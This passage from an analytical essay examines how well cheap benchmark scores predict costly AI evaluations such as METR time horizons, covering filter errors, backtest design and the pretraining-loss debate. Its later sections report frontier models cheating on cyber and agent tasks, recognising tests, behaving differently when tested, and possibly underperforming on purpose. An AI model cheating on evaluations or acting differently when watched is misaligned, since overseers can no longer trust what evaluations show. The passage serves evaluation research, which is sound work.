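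A shift of 1.0, which multiplies the readings by 2.7, doubles the error to 0.68. The nowcast is then almost twice the true horizon, and the surprise is about 2.3 standard deviations. Even so, the evaluation would fall inside the expected range about one time in three.

### Noisier evaluations

A variance of 0.23 is more realistic for a frontier model. A 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours implies roughly this value, since (ln(55/8.5)/3.92)² ≈ 0.227. It lies between the variances for Opus 4.5 on the larger suite (0.14) and Opus 4.6 (0.41).

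These wide intervals reflect METR's shortage of long tasks. According to Cotra, its set had only 19 software tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. In month 3 of the example, the horizon passes METR's old 16-hour limit for reliable measurements. Even with the November suite, Kinniment and colleagues warned in the title of their update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

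The next table repeats the calculation with the same noise in both evaluations. The error and overstatement are for a shift of 0.5, and the surprises are in standard deviations.

| Evaluation variance | First evaluation's weight after six months | Error in the nowcast | Overstatement | Surprise, shift of 0.5 | Surprise, shift of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 32% | 0.34 | 41% | 1.2 | 2.3 |
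| 0.23 | 11% | 0.44 | 56% | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.41 | 7% | 0.46 | 59% | 0.7 | 1.4 |

With a variance of 0.23, the gain in month 1 is 0.24/0.49, or 0.49, instead of 0.167. The filter gives less weight to the first evaluation and more to the benchmark readings, so the nowcast depends more on the mapping that converted those readings into hours. The error rises to 0.44. Noisier evaluations also provide a weaker test of the mapping. The second evaluation is now so imprecise that the surprise falls to 0.8 standard deviations, and the chance of a result outside the expected range falls from 22% to 13%.

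These two effects come from different evaluations. If only the first evaluation is noisy, the error is still 0.44, but the precise second evaluation makes the surprise 1.5 standard deviations. The shift is easier to detect than in the original example because it has caused a larger error. If only the second evaluation is noisy, the error stays at 0.34 and the surprise drops to 0.7 standard deviations.

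METR's evaluations share some error, but this makes little difference here. If half of the error variance were common to both evaluations, the surprise would rise only from 0.84 to 0.88 standard deviations, because the first evaluation has so little weight in the nowcast after six months.

A larger monthly shock also makes the filter give the readings more weight. If the evaluations again have a variance of 0.04, but the shock's variance is 0.04 instead of 0.01, the trend line's variance after six months is 0.28. The readings reduce it to 0.08, so they improve the estimate more than before. But the same shift of 0.5 now causes an error of 0.44, as it did with the noisy evaluations. A nowcaster who allows for sudden jumps in capability is therefore more likely to mistake a change in the benchmarks for a jump.

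Even inflated benchmark readings can slightly improve a nowcast on average when the evaluations are noisy. With an evaluation variance of 0.23, the trend line has a typical error of 0.54 after six months because its starting point was so uncertain, while the nowcast built on inflated readings has a typical error of 0.50. However, the filter's standard deviation for that nowcast is only 0.23, which makes it look much more precise than it is.

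If the second evaluation raises no alarm, the filter treats it as one more measurement. If its variance is 0.04, the gain is 0.53 and the evaluation cuts the error from 0.34 to 0.16. If its variance is 0.23, the gain is only 0.18 and the evaluation cuts the error from 0.44 to 0.36. In the second case, the nowcaster begins the next six months with an estimate still about 44% too high, and each new inflated reading pushes the error back towards 0.5.

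## Testing how well cheap scores predict costly evaluations

The worked example assumed that a cheap reading typically misses the true horizon by a factor of 1.65. In practice, a nowcaster has to measure that error on evaluations that were not used to fit the mapping. The same mapping can look accurate or poor depending on which evaluations are held back.

### Testing in the order that events happened

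The right test repeats the nowcaster's task as it would have looked on each past date. For each METR reading, in order of publication, the nowcaster should:

- delete every score and reading that was not yet public
- re-estimate the mapping from what remains
- predict the new reading from the model's benchmark scores, with a 95% interval
- predict it again from a trend line through the earlier readings, ignoring the scores
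- record both errors and whether the reading fell inside each interval.

A nowcast must at least predict better than the trend line. Benchmark scores and time horizons have both risen for years, so either would correlate with almost anything that has grown steadily, such as AI companies' revenue. The scores are useful only if models above trend on benchmarks also tend to be above trend on time horizon.

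Deleting later ECI values doesn't remove all later information, because Epoch AI estimates all its capability scores together. The current ECI of a model from 2024 depends partly on benchmarks that didn't exist then. A strict test requires rebuilding the index from the scores available on each date.

Errors in METR's readings also make a nowcast's advantage over the trend line look smaller. Suppose a nowcast typically misses the true horizon by 0.5 doublings and the trend line misses it by 1.0, so the nowcast halves the error. If METR's readings have a standard error of 0.54 doublings, as for Claude Opus 4.5, the errors measured against those readings will be about 0.74 and 1.14 doublings, and the nowcast will appear to reduce the error by only 35%.

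Checking the intervals takes many readings. If a nowcaster's 95% intervals really contain the result only 80% of the time, there is still a 21% chance that at least 18 of 20 independent results fall inside, which would look acceptable. Nguyen and Fithian had a similar difficulty when they compared their curves with a straight line. For most individual AI models, the difference in accuracy was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the advantage became clear only when they pooled all 26.

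### Why a random split is easier

A common shortcut is to fit the mapping to a random subset of models and predict the rest. This mostly tests interpolation, because the subset will usually include models newer than the ones being predicted, as well as close relatives from the same developer. A nowcaster predicting results for the next generation of models has neither to fit to.

Suppose that halfway through the data a new training method adds one doubling to the horizon at any given benchmark score. If the older and newer models cover the same range of scores, a line fitted using a random split falls about midway between the two groups and misses each by roughly half a doubling. With a split by date, the line is fitted only to the older models and misses the first newer ones by a full doubling. If the newer models also score higher, the error under the random split is even smaller, because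 a steeper line can account for much of the jump.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests its capability trend against later data, but does not test its mapping to time horizons this way. The team deliberately chose a difficult starting date, September 2024. Extending the trend from then slightly underestimated the frontier over the following year, because every model that advanced the frontier was a reasoning model. A nowcaster with benchmark scores for o1, an early reasoning model, would have seen the improvement in its capability estimate. The test does not show whether the old mapping would have converted that estimate into the right time horizon.

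### From capability scores to time horizons

The mapping itself got a random split. The *Rosetta Stone* team fitted a line between estimated capability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models with both measurements, and used the other 40% to check it. The result was an R² of 0.85. On held-out data, R² is:

R² = 1 − (average squared prediction error) / (variance of the held-out values)

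A perfect prediction scores 1. Guessing the held-out average every time scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative.

| Predictor of the log time horizon | R² |
|---|---|
| Capability estimated from many benchmarks | 0.85 |
| GPQA Diamond alone | 0.75 |
| FrontierMath alone | 0.97 |
| Median of 18 single benchmarks | 0.62 |
| SWE-bench Verified alone, LiveBench alone | Negative |

FrontierMath's result is weak evidence because only about 10 models had both measurements, which left around four for testing. Six single benchmarks beat the combined capability score, but each had at most 13 models, about half as many as the combined score. The combined score was probably tested on only about ten models, in one random split. Repeating the split many times would show how much of the difference between 0.85 and 0.75 was due to chance.

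The negative result for SWE-bench Verified is surprising because it tests programming, as do most of METR's tasks. A small sample may also explain this result. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of choosing an indicator because its subject matter resembles the target's.

R² also depends on how varied the models are. If the held-out horizons have a standard deviation of three doublings, an R² of 0.85 implies a typical error of 1.16 doublings, which is a factor of 2.2, or about four months of progress at METR's latest rate. Among recent models whose horizons have a standard deviation of only one doubling, the same error would give an R² of −0.35. A mapping can therefore have a high R² across many generations and still be unable to separate this year's models.

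The fitted formula is:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

Here C is a model's capability on the scale that sets WinoGrande's difficulty at 0. The paper doesn't state the unit of the horizon, but it must be minutes, because the formula gives 7.0 for GPT-4o's capability of 1.77, and METR measured GPT-4o's horizon as 9.2 minutes with its old testing software.

The units also need care in the paper's long-range forecast, which extrapolates to a capability of 4.4 in October 2028 and converts this to a horizon of 17 weeks. The formula gives about 115,000 minutes for 4.4, which is 11 weeks of 168 hours or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. The paper's figure is closer to the first, so it appears to count calendar weeks, although METR's horizons are in working time. Seventeen calendar weeks contain as many hours as 71 working weeks.

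Because capability is in the exponent, small differences in capability noticeably change the predicted horizon. The ten most capable models in the paper were within about 0.2 units of one another, which corresponds to a twofold range of predicted horizons. The formula's typical error was about the same size, so it could not have ranked those models reliably.

### Predicting agent benchmarks from selected questions

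A nowcaster can also choose individual questions that predict a particular target well. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) did this for four agentic benchmarks, in which models use tools over many steps: GAIA, SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multimodal and SWT-Bench. It started with about 59,700 questions from 19 cheap benchmarks, and scores for 14 models.

Their method selects some questions because models that answer them correctly also tend to do well on the target. It selects others because they are related to the target and capture the main differences among models across the whole pool. A regression then predicts the target score from the answers to the selected questions. Each target has only a few hundred tasks, so its score is noisy. The method resamples those tasks to avoid fitting the noise.

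Song and colleagues tested the method by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its score from the other 13. The average error was under 4 percentage points, the rank correlation was above 0.80, and the predictions put about 85% of pairs of models in the right order. They estimate that running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified costs $1.19 a task, or about $595 for all 500 tasks. Most of the cheap benchmarks cost less than two cents a question, so 100 questions from one of them would cost less than $2.

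With so many questions and so few models, some questions will match the target by accident. Among 13 models, roughly one unrelated question in a thousand would have a rank correlation with the target stronger than 0.8 in either direction. This pool would contain about 60 such questions, enough to fill more than half of a 100-question proxy. Song and colleagues guard against this by selecting questions without using the held-out model, so accidental matches should increase the error they report.

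But leaving out one model at a time doesn't properly test prediction of future models, because most held-out models have contemporaries among the other 13. Only the newest has to be predicted entirely from older ones. The targets are also easier than a safety evaluation in one respect, because a program can mark them. *PACE* is good evidence that scores on cheap questions help predict agent performance, but weaker evidence that a proxy chosen this year will work on next year's models.

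### A backtest by date and a forecast for 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, came much closer to the right design. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on. The targets were six ordinary benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro.

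| Information about the new model | Typical error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Main component of its other benchmark scores | 6.8 |
| Chatbot Arena rating, from users' votes between pairs of answers | 8.0 |
| Computation used in pretraining | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

The first row is the closest to a nowcast, since all but one of the new model's scores are known. The component excluded the target benchmark and was calculated only from data available at the time. The error was less than half the error from using release date alone.

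That comparison makes the scores look somewhat better than they are, because the data include small models, and release date is a poor predictor of how good a small model is. For frontier models, Pimpale and colleagues tested forecasts that started from the release date and used none of the new model's scores. Predicting the benchmark directly from the date gave an error of 12.5 points. Predicting the main component from the date, and then the benchmark from that component, reduced the error to 8.2 points. So a general measure of capability helped even when it had to be forecast itself, although these errors come from very few frontier models.

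In February 2025 they applied the method to agent benchmarks, using the Chatbot Arena rating as the measure of capability because nearly every frontier model had one. They forecast that by January 2026 the best models would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple software setup and 87% with the best setups available. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks with their own simple tools and 62.2% with the best public ones.

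Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had one of the highest scores at the deadline. Anthropic reported 80.9%, six points below the forecast for the best setups. The benchmark's maintainers got about 74% from the same model using a minimal setup with only a command line, 20 points above the forecast for simple setups. The forecast was about right on the level of the frontier but wrong about the gap between setups, which shrank from 29 points to about 7. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method would be too conservative because it left out the gains from letting models reason for longer.

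The forecast also included Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark that soon stopped being useful as a target. Kouremetis (2026) reports in *Every Model Cheats* that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 described Cybench as saturated, with pass rates near 100%.

### The same ranking with different distances

Many tests of proxies report how well the proxies rank models, but a nowcast of the time horizon must also get the distances between models right. When capability is measured in doublings of the time horizon, placing the newest model one unit too high doubles its predicted horizon, even if its rank is right.

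*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how large this effect can be in a different application, estimating how fast the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen. Zhu fitted a capability scale to 4,605 benchmark scores, with ten older benchmarks linking the early models to the recent ones. Six of these ten seemed to behave differently for models of different release years even after Zhu allowed for ceilings, a pattern consistent with test questions leaking into training data.

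Zhu then dropped those six benchmarks from the links and refitted the scale. The rankings hardly changed (rank correlation 0.998), but the estimated fall in prices changed a lot under two of three ways of handling the error in the capability estimates.

| Treatment of error in capability | Annual fall in log price, all ten links | Without the six | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat each estimate as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |
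| Pull uncertain estimates towards the average | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Draw plausible values from the benchmark scores | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |

In the first row, the estimated annual fall in price shrinks from 59% to 32%. The average capability of the models on sale rose by about 1.5 standard deviations on either scale, so the difference comes from the estimated effect of capability on price, which roughly halved. In a nowcast, the loading λ likewise converts capability into the quantity of interest, so a nowcaster should refit it without any suspect benchmarks and check whether the predictions change.

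The evidence is weaker in the last row, which uses the treatment Zhu chose in advance and has an interval that includes zero. But this treatment has its own bias, because it draws the plausible values without using prices. That weakens the estimated relation between capability and price to about 0.61 of its strength in the first row. A nowcaster who drew capabilities from benchmark scores alone and then regressed horizons on the draws would get too small a loading for the same reason. Estimating the benchmark and horizon equations together avoids this.

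### Capability and propensity

Time horizons and agent benchmarks measure what a model can do. Many safety evaluations measure propensity, or what a model tends to do, such as whether it refuses to help with a weapon or cheats on a task. There is less reason to expect benchmark scores to predict propensity, because developers can change a model's behavior without changing its abilities much.

A safety test's name doesn't always show whether it measures safety or general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. More recently, Ai2's *BenchMIRT* analysed 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without using labels for what each benchmark was supposed to measure. It found two main dimensions, corresponding to safety and general reasoning.

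Most tests of how models respond to harmful requests loaded on the safety dimension. BBQ, a test of social bias, was much closer to general reasoning, partly because its questions require a model to keep track of who did what. WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, also loaded mainly on reasoning. Its loading was negative because in Ai2's version a model gets credit for refusing or failing to give the dangerous answer. An index of general capability might therefore predict WMDP scores well, provided the nowcaster accounts for the negative sign.

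Dangerous knowledge is only part of biological risk. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological topics. They separately measured what the models knew, how well they resisted repeated attempts to get around their safeguards, and how usable their harmful answers were when they did comply. Over 41 months of releases, knowledge rose within every family of models, but resistance improved in only some families, and the usability of harmful answers stayed within an 8.6-point range on a 100-point scale.

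The correlations among the three measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. With only 12 models, a correlation of 0.56 has a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.86, so the true relation could be fairly strong. The different trends over time are better evidence than these correlations that knowledge and resistance need separate nowcasts. The scores for harmful answers are also rough, since the AI judge rated them about 18 points higher than human experts did.

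### Cheating in cyber evaluations

In cyber evaluations, a model's propensity to cheat can distort the measurement of its capability. Kouremetis ran 22 frontier models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited 1,518 runs individually. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online or reading the answer from the test system's files. Without the passes that involved cheating, the average was 26.1%, and for some models the raw pass rate was up to five times the rate without cheating.

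A nowcast of raw pass rates would predict a mixture of skill and willingness to cheat, and that mixture depends on the prompt. Increasingly strict instructions not to cheat reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under some of the stricter prompts. A change of prompt between two evaluations could therefore look like a change in capability.

METR's readings have the same weakness. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. In AISI's own analysis of cyber tasks, every model tried to cheat at least sometimes. More capable models did not try more often, and AISI concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, had a large influence on cheating.

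### Whether capability predicts cheating

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, has the widest public comparison of cheating rates. It reports how often each of 20 models cheated on ordinary agent tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives results for most of the models.

| Model or group | Share of runs with cheating |
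|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The developer explains these cheating rates more convincingly than capability does. The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, and GPT-6.2 Sol has almost the same rate as Astra, a more expensive model. Some of the most capable models are at the top of the table, so a regression on these figures might well find that capability predicts less cheating. But if those two companies both build very capable models and train harder against cheating, high capability and low cheating rates will occur together even if neither causes the other. The relation would then fail for the next capable model from a company that trained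 differently.

Cheating rates can also change quickly within one company. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, so using the older model's rate to estimate the newer one's would have given a figure more than three times too high. Sampling error probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since the interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%.

Good results on one kind of safety test also don't reliably predict good results on another. Google's newest models had higher cheating rates than the leaders, but Faisal reports that they were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. A single "safety" state would hide this difference, just as a single capability state can hide the difference between mathematics and programming.

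A nowcaster has less need to infer this sort of conduct from other scores. Gray Swan runs the same 25 scenarios on new models, with five repetitions of each variant, and its reports on GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon are dated mid-November, within weeks of the tracker's launch. When testing a propensity directly takes so little effort, it is better to run the test on the new model than to predict the result from the model's capability.

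## How new kinds of model break the mapping

A backtest shows only how well a mapping worked on past models. It can fail on the next model if developers have changed their training methods or testers have changed the tests. The equation at risk is the one that predicts the target from capability:

yₘ = a + λCₘ + uₘ + eₘ

A nowcaster takes a and λ from older models, assumes that uₘ averages zero, and infers Cₘ from the indicators. If new models have longer horizons than older models with the same estimated capability, then a has risen, so the nowcast is too low. If benchmark questions have become easier for new models in a way that doesn't help them on the target, then the difficulties Dᵢ have fallen, so the nowcaster overestimates Cₘ and the nowcast is too high.

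### A new training stage and the dispute over pretraining loss

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, and the training procedure reinforces whatever led to success. Pretraining loss reflects only the first stage. If ℓₘ is a model's loss, its measurement equation is:

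ℓₘ = k − ρ(Cₘ − qₘ) + error

Here k and ρ are constants, and qₘ is the capability that later training adds. If qₘ was close to zero for the older models, a nowcaster who infers capability from loss will miss this addition in the new ones, and the nowcast will be too low by λqₘ.

In November 2026 this weakness became the subject of a public dispute. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed loss as a measure for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. Pachocki argued that most AI methods use intelligence that comes from training a model to compress text or, equivalently, to predict it, so progress in this one simple process should explain much of the progress in AI.

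overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has since gone below 0.8. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, this number is the average of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token. A loss of 0.91 therefore means a typical probability of 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%. Pachocki reported that a model at about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expected further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. That forecast is itself a mapping from loss to capability, and it extends beyond the data.

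Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December and published the company's own loss curve. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as a set of "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, the first being that it leaves out RL.

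oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an AI-written Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives figures for four OpenAI models. Their capability scores are on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. It draws on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
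|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

At the same loss, o1 scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. The effect is smaller for Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss and score 130, 133 and 140.

Across the four OpenAI models, the correlation between loss and AECI is 0.08, which is weak and has the wrong sign. But these models are examples that support Kaplan's argument, and a wider set would probably show a stronger relation. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that an unreleased Anthropic model from November improved markedly on both measures.

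The same failure occurs in METR's time horizons, the target of the nowcast. With the January task suite and its new testing software, METR measured horizons of 5 minutes for GPT-4o and 119 minutes for o3. A mapping from loss would have predicted almost the same horizon for both models, although the measured horizons differ by 4.6 doublings.

Kaplan's second drawback is that developers can change the loss through how they set up training or format the test. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their levels. Tokenization alone can make a large difference. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 10% fewer tokens and the model predicts the whole text equally well, the loss per token rises from 0.90 to 1.00, which is more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

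### When pretraining speeds up again

OpenAI's figures contain a second break. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the 13 models for which OpenAI had published a loss, measured on held-out text from its own codebase. The paper's fitted line falls by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast.

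The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

A nowcast based on loss would now err in the opposite direction. From 2019 to 2025 the frontier time horizon doubled every 196 days on average, but loss hardly moved for most of the last three of those years. A regression on these data would attribute the gains from RL to the small fall in loss, so its coefficient on loss would be much too large. When loss began to fall 7.1 times as fast, the regression would have predicted a doubling time of 28 days. METR's latest estimate is about 110 days, so the predicted growth rate would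 have been about four times the estimated one.

The size of the break is uncertain. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but does not rule it out, because OpenAI says its held-out sample is small. OpenAI may also not have corrected for a tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Because the test text is code, a developer that adds more code to the training data can lower the loss without improving the model equally elsewhere. In that case the nowcast is too high.

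Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested how quickly the relation between loss and capability changes. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the loss of each one's base model on text from after its training data ended. The losses were adjusted for differences between tokenizers. A regression then predicted each model's ECI from its loss and its release date:

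ECI = constant − b × loss + c × release date

The regression fits well (R² = 0.90). The estimate of c is 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), so two models with the same loss, released a year apart, would differ by about 7 points. The frontier for open-weight models rose by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast as progress overall (interval 35% to 75%). The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages or miscellaneous text instead of code, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's test text was code.

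A mapping from loss to ECI that leaves out the release date therefore falls behind by about three months of progress every six months. Including the date corrects the average drift but not a sudden step such as the one from GPT-4o to o1. The 6.9 points also combine several causes. Better RL and longer reasoning add real capability, but training towards the benchmarks would also raise the ECI at a fixed loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models.

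### Progress where a program can check the answer

RL affects benchmark scores, but perhaps not in the same proportion as it affects the target. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Taken literally, these figures imply that each ECI point corresponded to 26% fewer doublings of the horizon than before, since 1.4/1.9 is 0.74. That would mean the loading λ had fallen, and a nowcaster using the old value would have overestimated the horizon's growth rate by 36%. But there were few frontier models on either side of each break, so the two accelerations could have been the same size.

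RL could change the relation because it works better on some kinds of task than others. In mathematics and programming, a program can check thousands of attempts and reward the successful ones. A good choice of research direction is harder to reward because success is poorly defined and may take months to confirm. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the central question about METR's November results is how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to such work.

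Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that need judgement and bear on whether AI can automate AI research. Models failed to design a useful evaluation and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and said researchers had much more work to do to understand this fully.

A nowcast of judgement based on programming and mathematics scores would probably have been too high for these models. In the equation for such a target, uₘ is negative on average for models whose scores come from RL on checkable tasks. The results don't show how negative it is, because if none of the designs is useful, the models might be just short of producing a useful one or very far from it. METR would need results from several generations of models to estimate a loading for either task.

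An index that combines checkable tasks and judgement tasks can give wrong nowcasts for both. Suppose half of its benchmarks are easy to check and half require judgement, and a new training method raises capability by two units on the first half and one unit on the second. The index rises by 1.5 units, so a nowcast based on it is half a unit too low for a checkable target and half a unit too high for a judgement target.

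Automatic checking can also overstate success within a single subject. METR's *Notes* summarises a March 2026 analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model has to fix a fault in real software and a program tests the result. Maintainers of the software would have rejected roughly half of the passing fixes written by recent AI agents. The mapping can account for this if the share of passing fixes that maintainers would accept stays constant, but it fails if that share changes. Suppose the pass rate rises from 60% to 80% while the acceptable share falls from 60% to 50%. The rate of acceptable fixes then rises only from 36% to 40%, but a nowcaster who assumed a constant share would predict 48%.

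### Training towards the benchmark

Customers and investors compare AI models by their benchmark scores, so developers have a reason to target the scores themselves. Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975, holds that a statistical relation tends to break down once people use it for control. The original example was monetary policy, where the relation between the money supply and the rest of the economy became less reliable when governments used it to guide policy.

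Leaked questions are the simplest case. Suppose a share c of a benchmark's questions, with answers, has entered a model's training data, and the model now gets all of them right. Its expected score rises from p to:

c + (1 − c)p

If 20% of a benchmark's questions have leaked, a model that would have scored 50% now scores 60%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, that raises the model's estimated capability by 1.9 ECI points. With WeirdML's shallower slope of 0.08, the same leak adds 5.1 points, or more than four months of progress at 14 points a year. The leak has the same effect in the benchmark equation as a fall in Dᵢ, so the nowcast is too high. Leaks may also explain why the difficulty of some benchmarks in Zhu's study seemed to depend on a model's release year.

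Training on problems that closely resemble the benchmark's can have a similar effect without any leak. If the training also helps with METR's tasks, scores and horizons rise together and the nowcast of METR's result stays accurate. But METR's horizon may then be a worse guide to ordinary work, which the training didn't cover.

The Lucas critique is a related idea from economics. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that relations estimated from past data depend on the policies people were responding to at the time, so a new policy can change them. For example, workers who expect a government to tolerate inflation will ask for larger pay rises, and the old relation between inflation and unemployment will no longer hold, even if nobody has manipulated a statistic.

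Kaplan's third drawback is close to the Lucas critique. A limit on loss would push developers to work more on RL, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Capability at a given loss would then probably rise faster than the 6.9 points a year that Ivanov found, because none of the developers in those data faced a limit. Ivanov has a similar reservation about a world with such a limit.

A cap would also reverse the usual effect of Goodhart's law. Developers want high benchmark scores, which make a nowcast too high. Under a cap, they would also want their models' loss to look high, which would make a nowcast based on loss too low. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text that contains a Z, but it could be arbitrarily capable.

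### Different tools and computing budgets

Benchmarks and safety evaluations often give a model different tools, numbers of attempts and amounts of computation. The mapping accounts for these differences as long as they affect old and new models equally. It breaks when a new kind of model makes better use of the extra resources than older models did.

Suppose that ten times as much computation does not help an older model but raises a reasoning model's odds of success fourfold, such as from a 33% chance to a 67% chance. In METR's curve, with β equal to 0.6, the reasoning model's horizon grows by ln 4/0.6, or 2.3 doublings. If the benchmark runs use the small budget and METR uses the large one, a mapping fitted to older models will underestimate the horizon by 2.3 doublings. In the target equation, a is 2.3 higher for reasoning models. If testers run the benchmarks with the larger budget instead,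 the nowcast will be too high.

WeirdML V2 may be a real example of a cheap test that misses such gains. Epoch AI built an index from WeirdML V2's results and found that a single straight line fitted the data best, with no sign of the acceleration that appeared in other metrics. The test allows only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on working under these restrictions. A program can check whether the code works, so ease of checking doesn't fully explain where progress has been fastest.

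Changes in testing software have had smaller effects, at least in METR's data. When METR compared its old and new software on the same tasks for five models, the new software changed the horizon by −0.62 doublings for GPT-4o, −0.27 for o3, −0.10 for Claude Opus 4.5, +0.07 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and +0.43 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average is −0.1, so applying one correction to all models would have removed almost none of these differences. Only GPT-4o and o3 had a statistically significant difference in task scores, and some of the variation is chance.

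### Models that recognise tests

Some models can recognise when they are being tested, and may then not behave as they would in ordinary use. This matters most for evaluations of propensity. METR summarises a November 2026 study in which investigator agents explored 19 alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 capability evaluations. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds of evaluation apart.

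Suppose a model cheats in 20% of ordinary runs but only 2% of the runs it recognises as tests. If it recognises 10% of tests, its measured cheating rate is 18.2%. A later model with the same habits that recognises 60% of tests has a measured rate of 9.2%, about half as high, even though it cheats just as often in ordinary use.

The constant in the propensity equation falls as models get better at recognising tests. A mapping fitted to earlier evaluations would at first overestimate cheating in the new test. Once refitted, the mapping may predict the test result well but seriously underestimate cheating in ordinary use. If more capable models also recognise more tests, greater capability will seem to improve behaviour. In a capability evaluation, a model that did less than its best would score below its true capability, and a nowcast above that score might be closer to the truth.

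A test can also miss bad behaviour even when the model doesn't recognise it as a test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff who had begun to use it saw new kinds of failure that the existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new evaluations. Models that run for longer have more opportunities to do something unwanted. If the chance were 0.1% in each hour, a one-hour test would find a problem in one run out of a thousand, but about 10% of 100-hour runs would contain one. A nowcast of the short test's result would therefore underestimate the risk in long runs.

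### Saturated benchmarks and redefined targets

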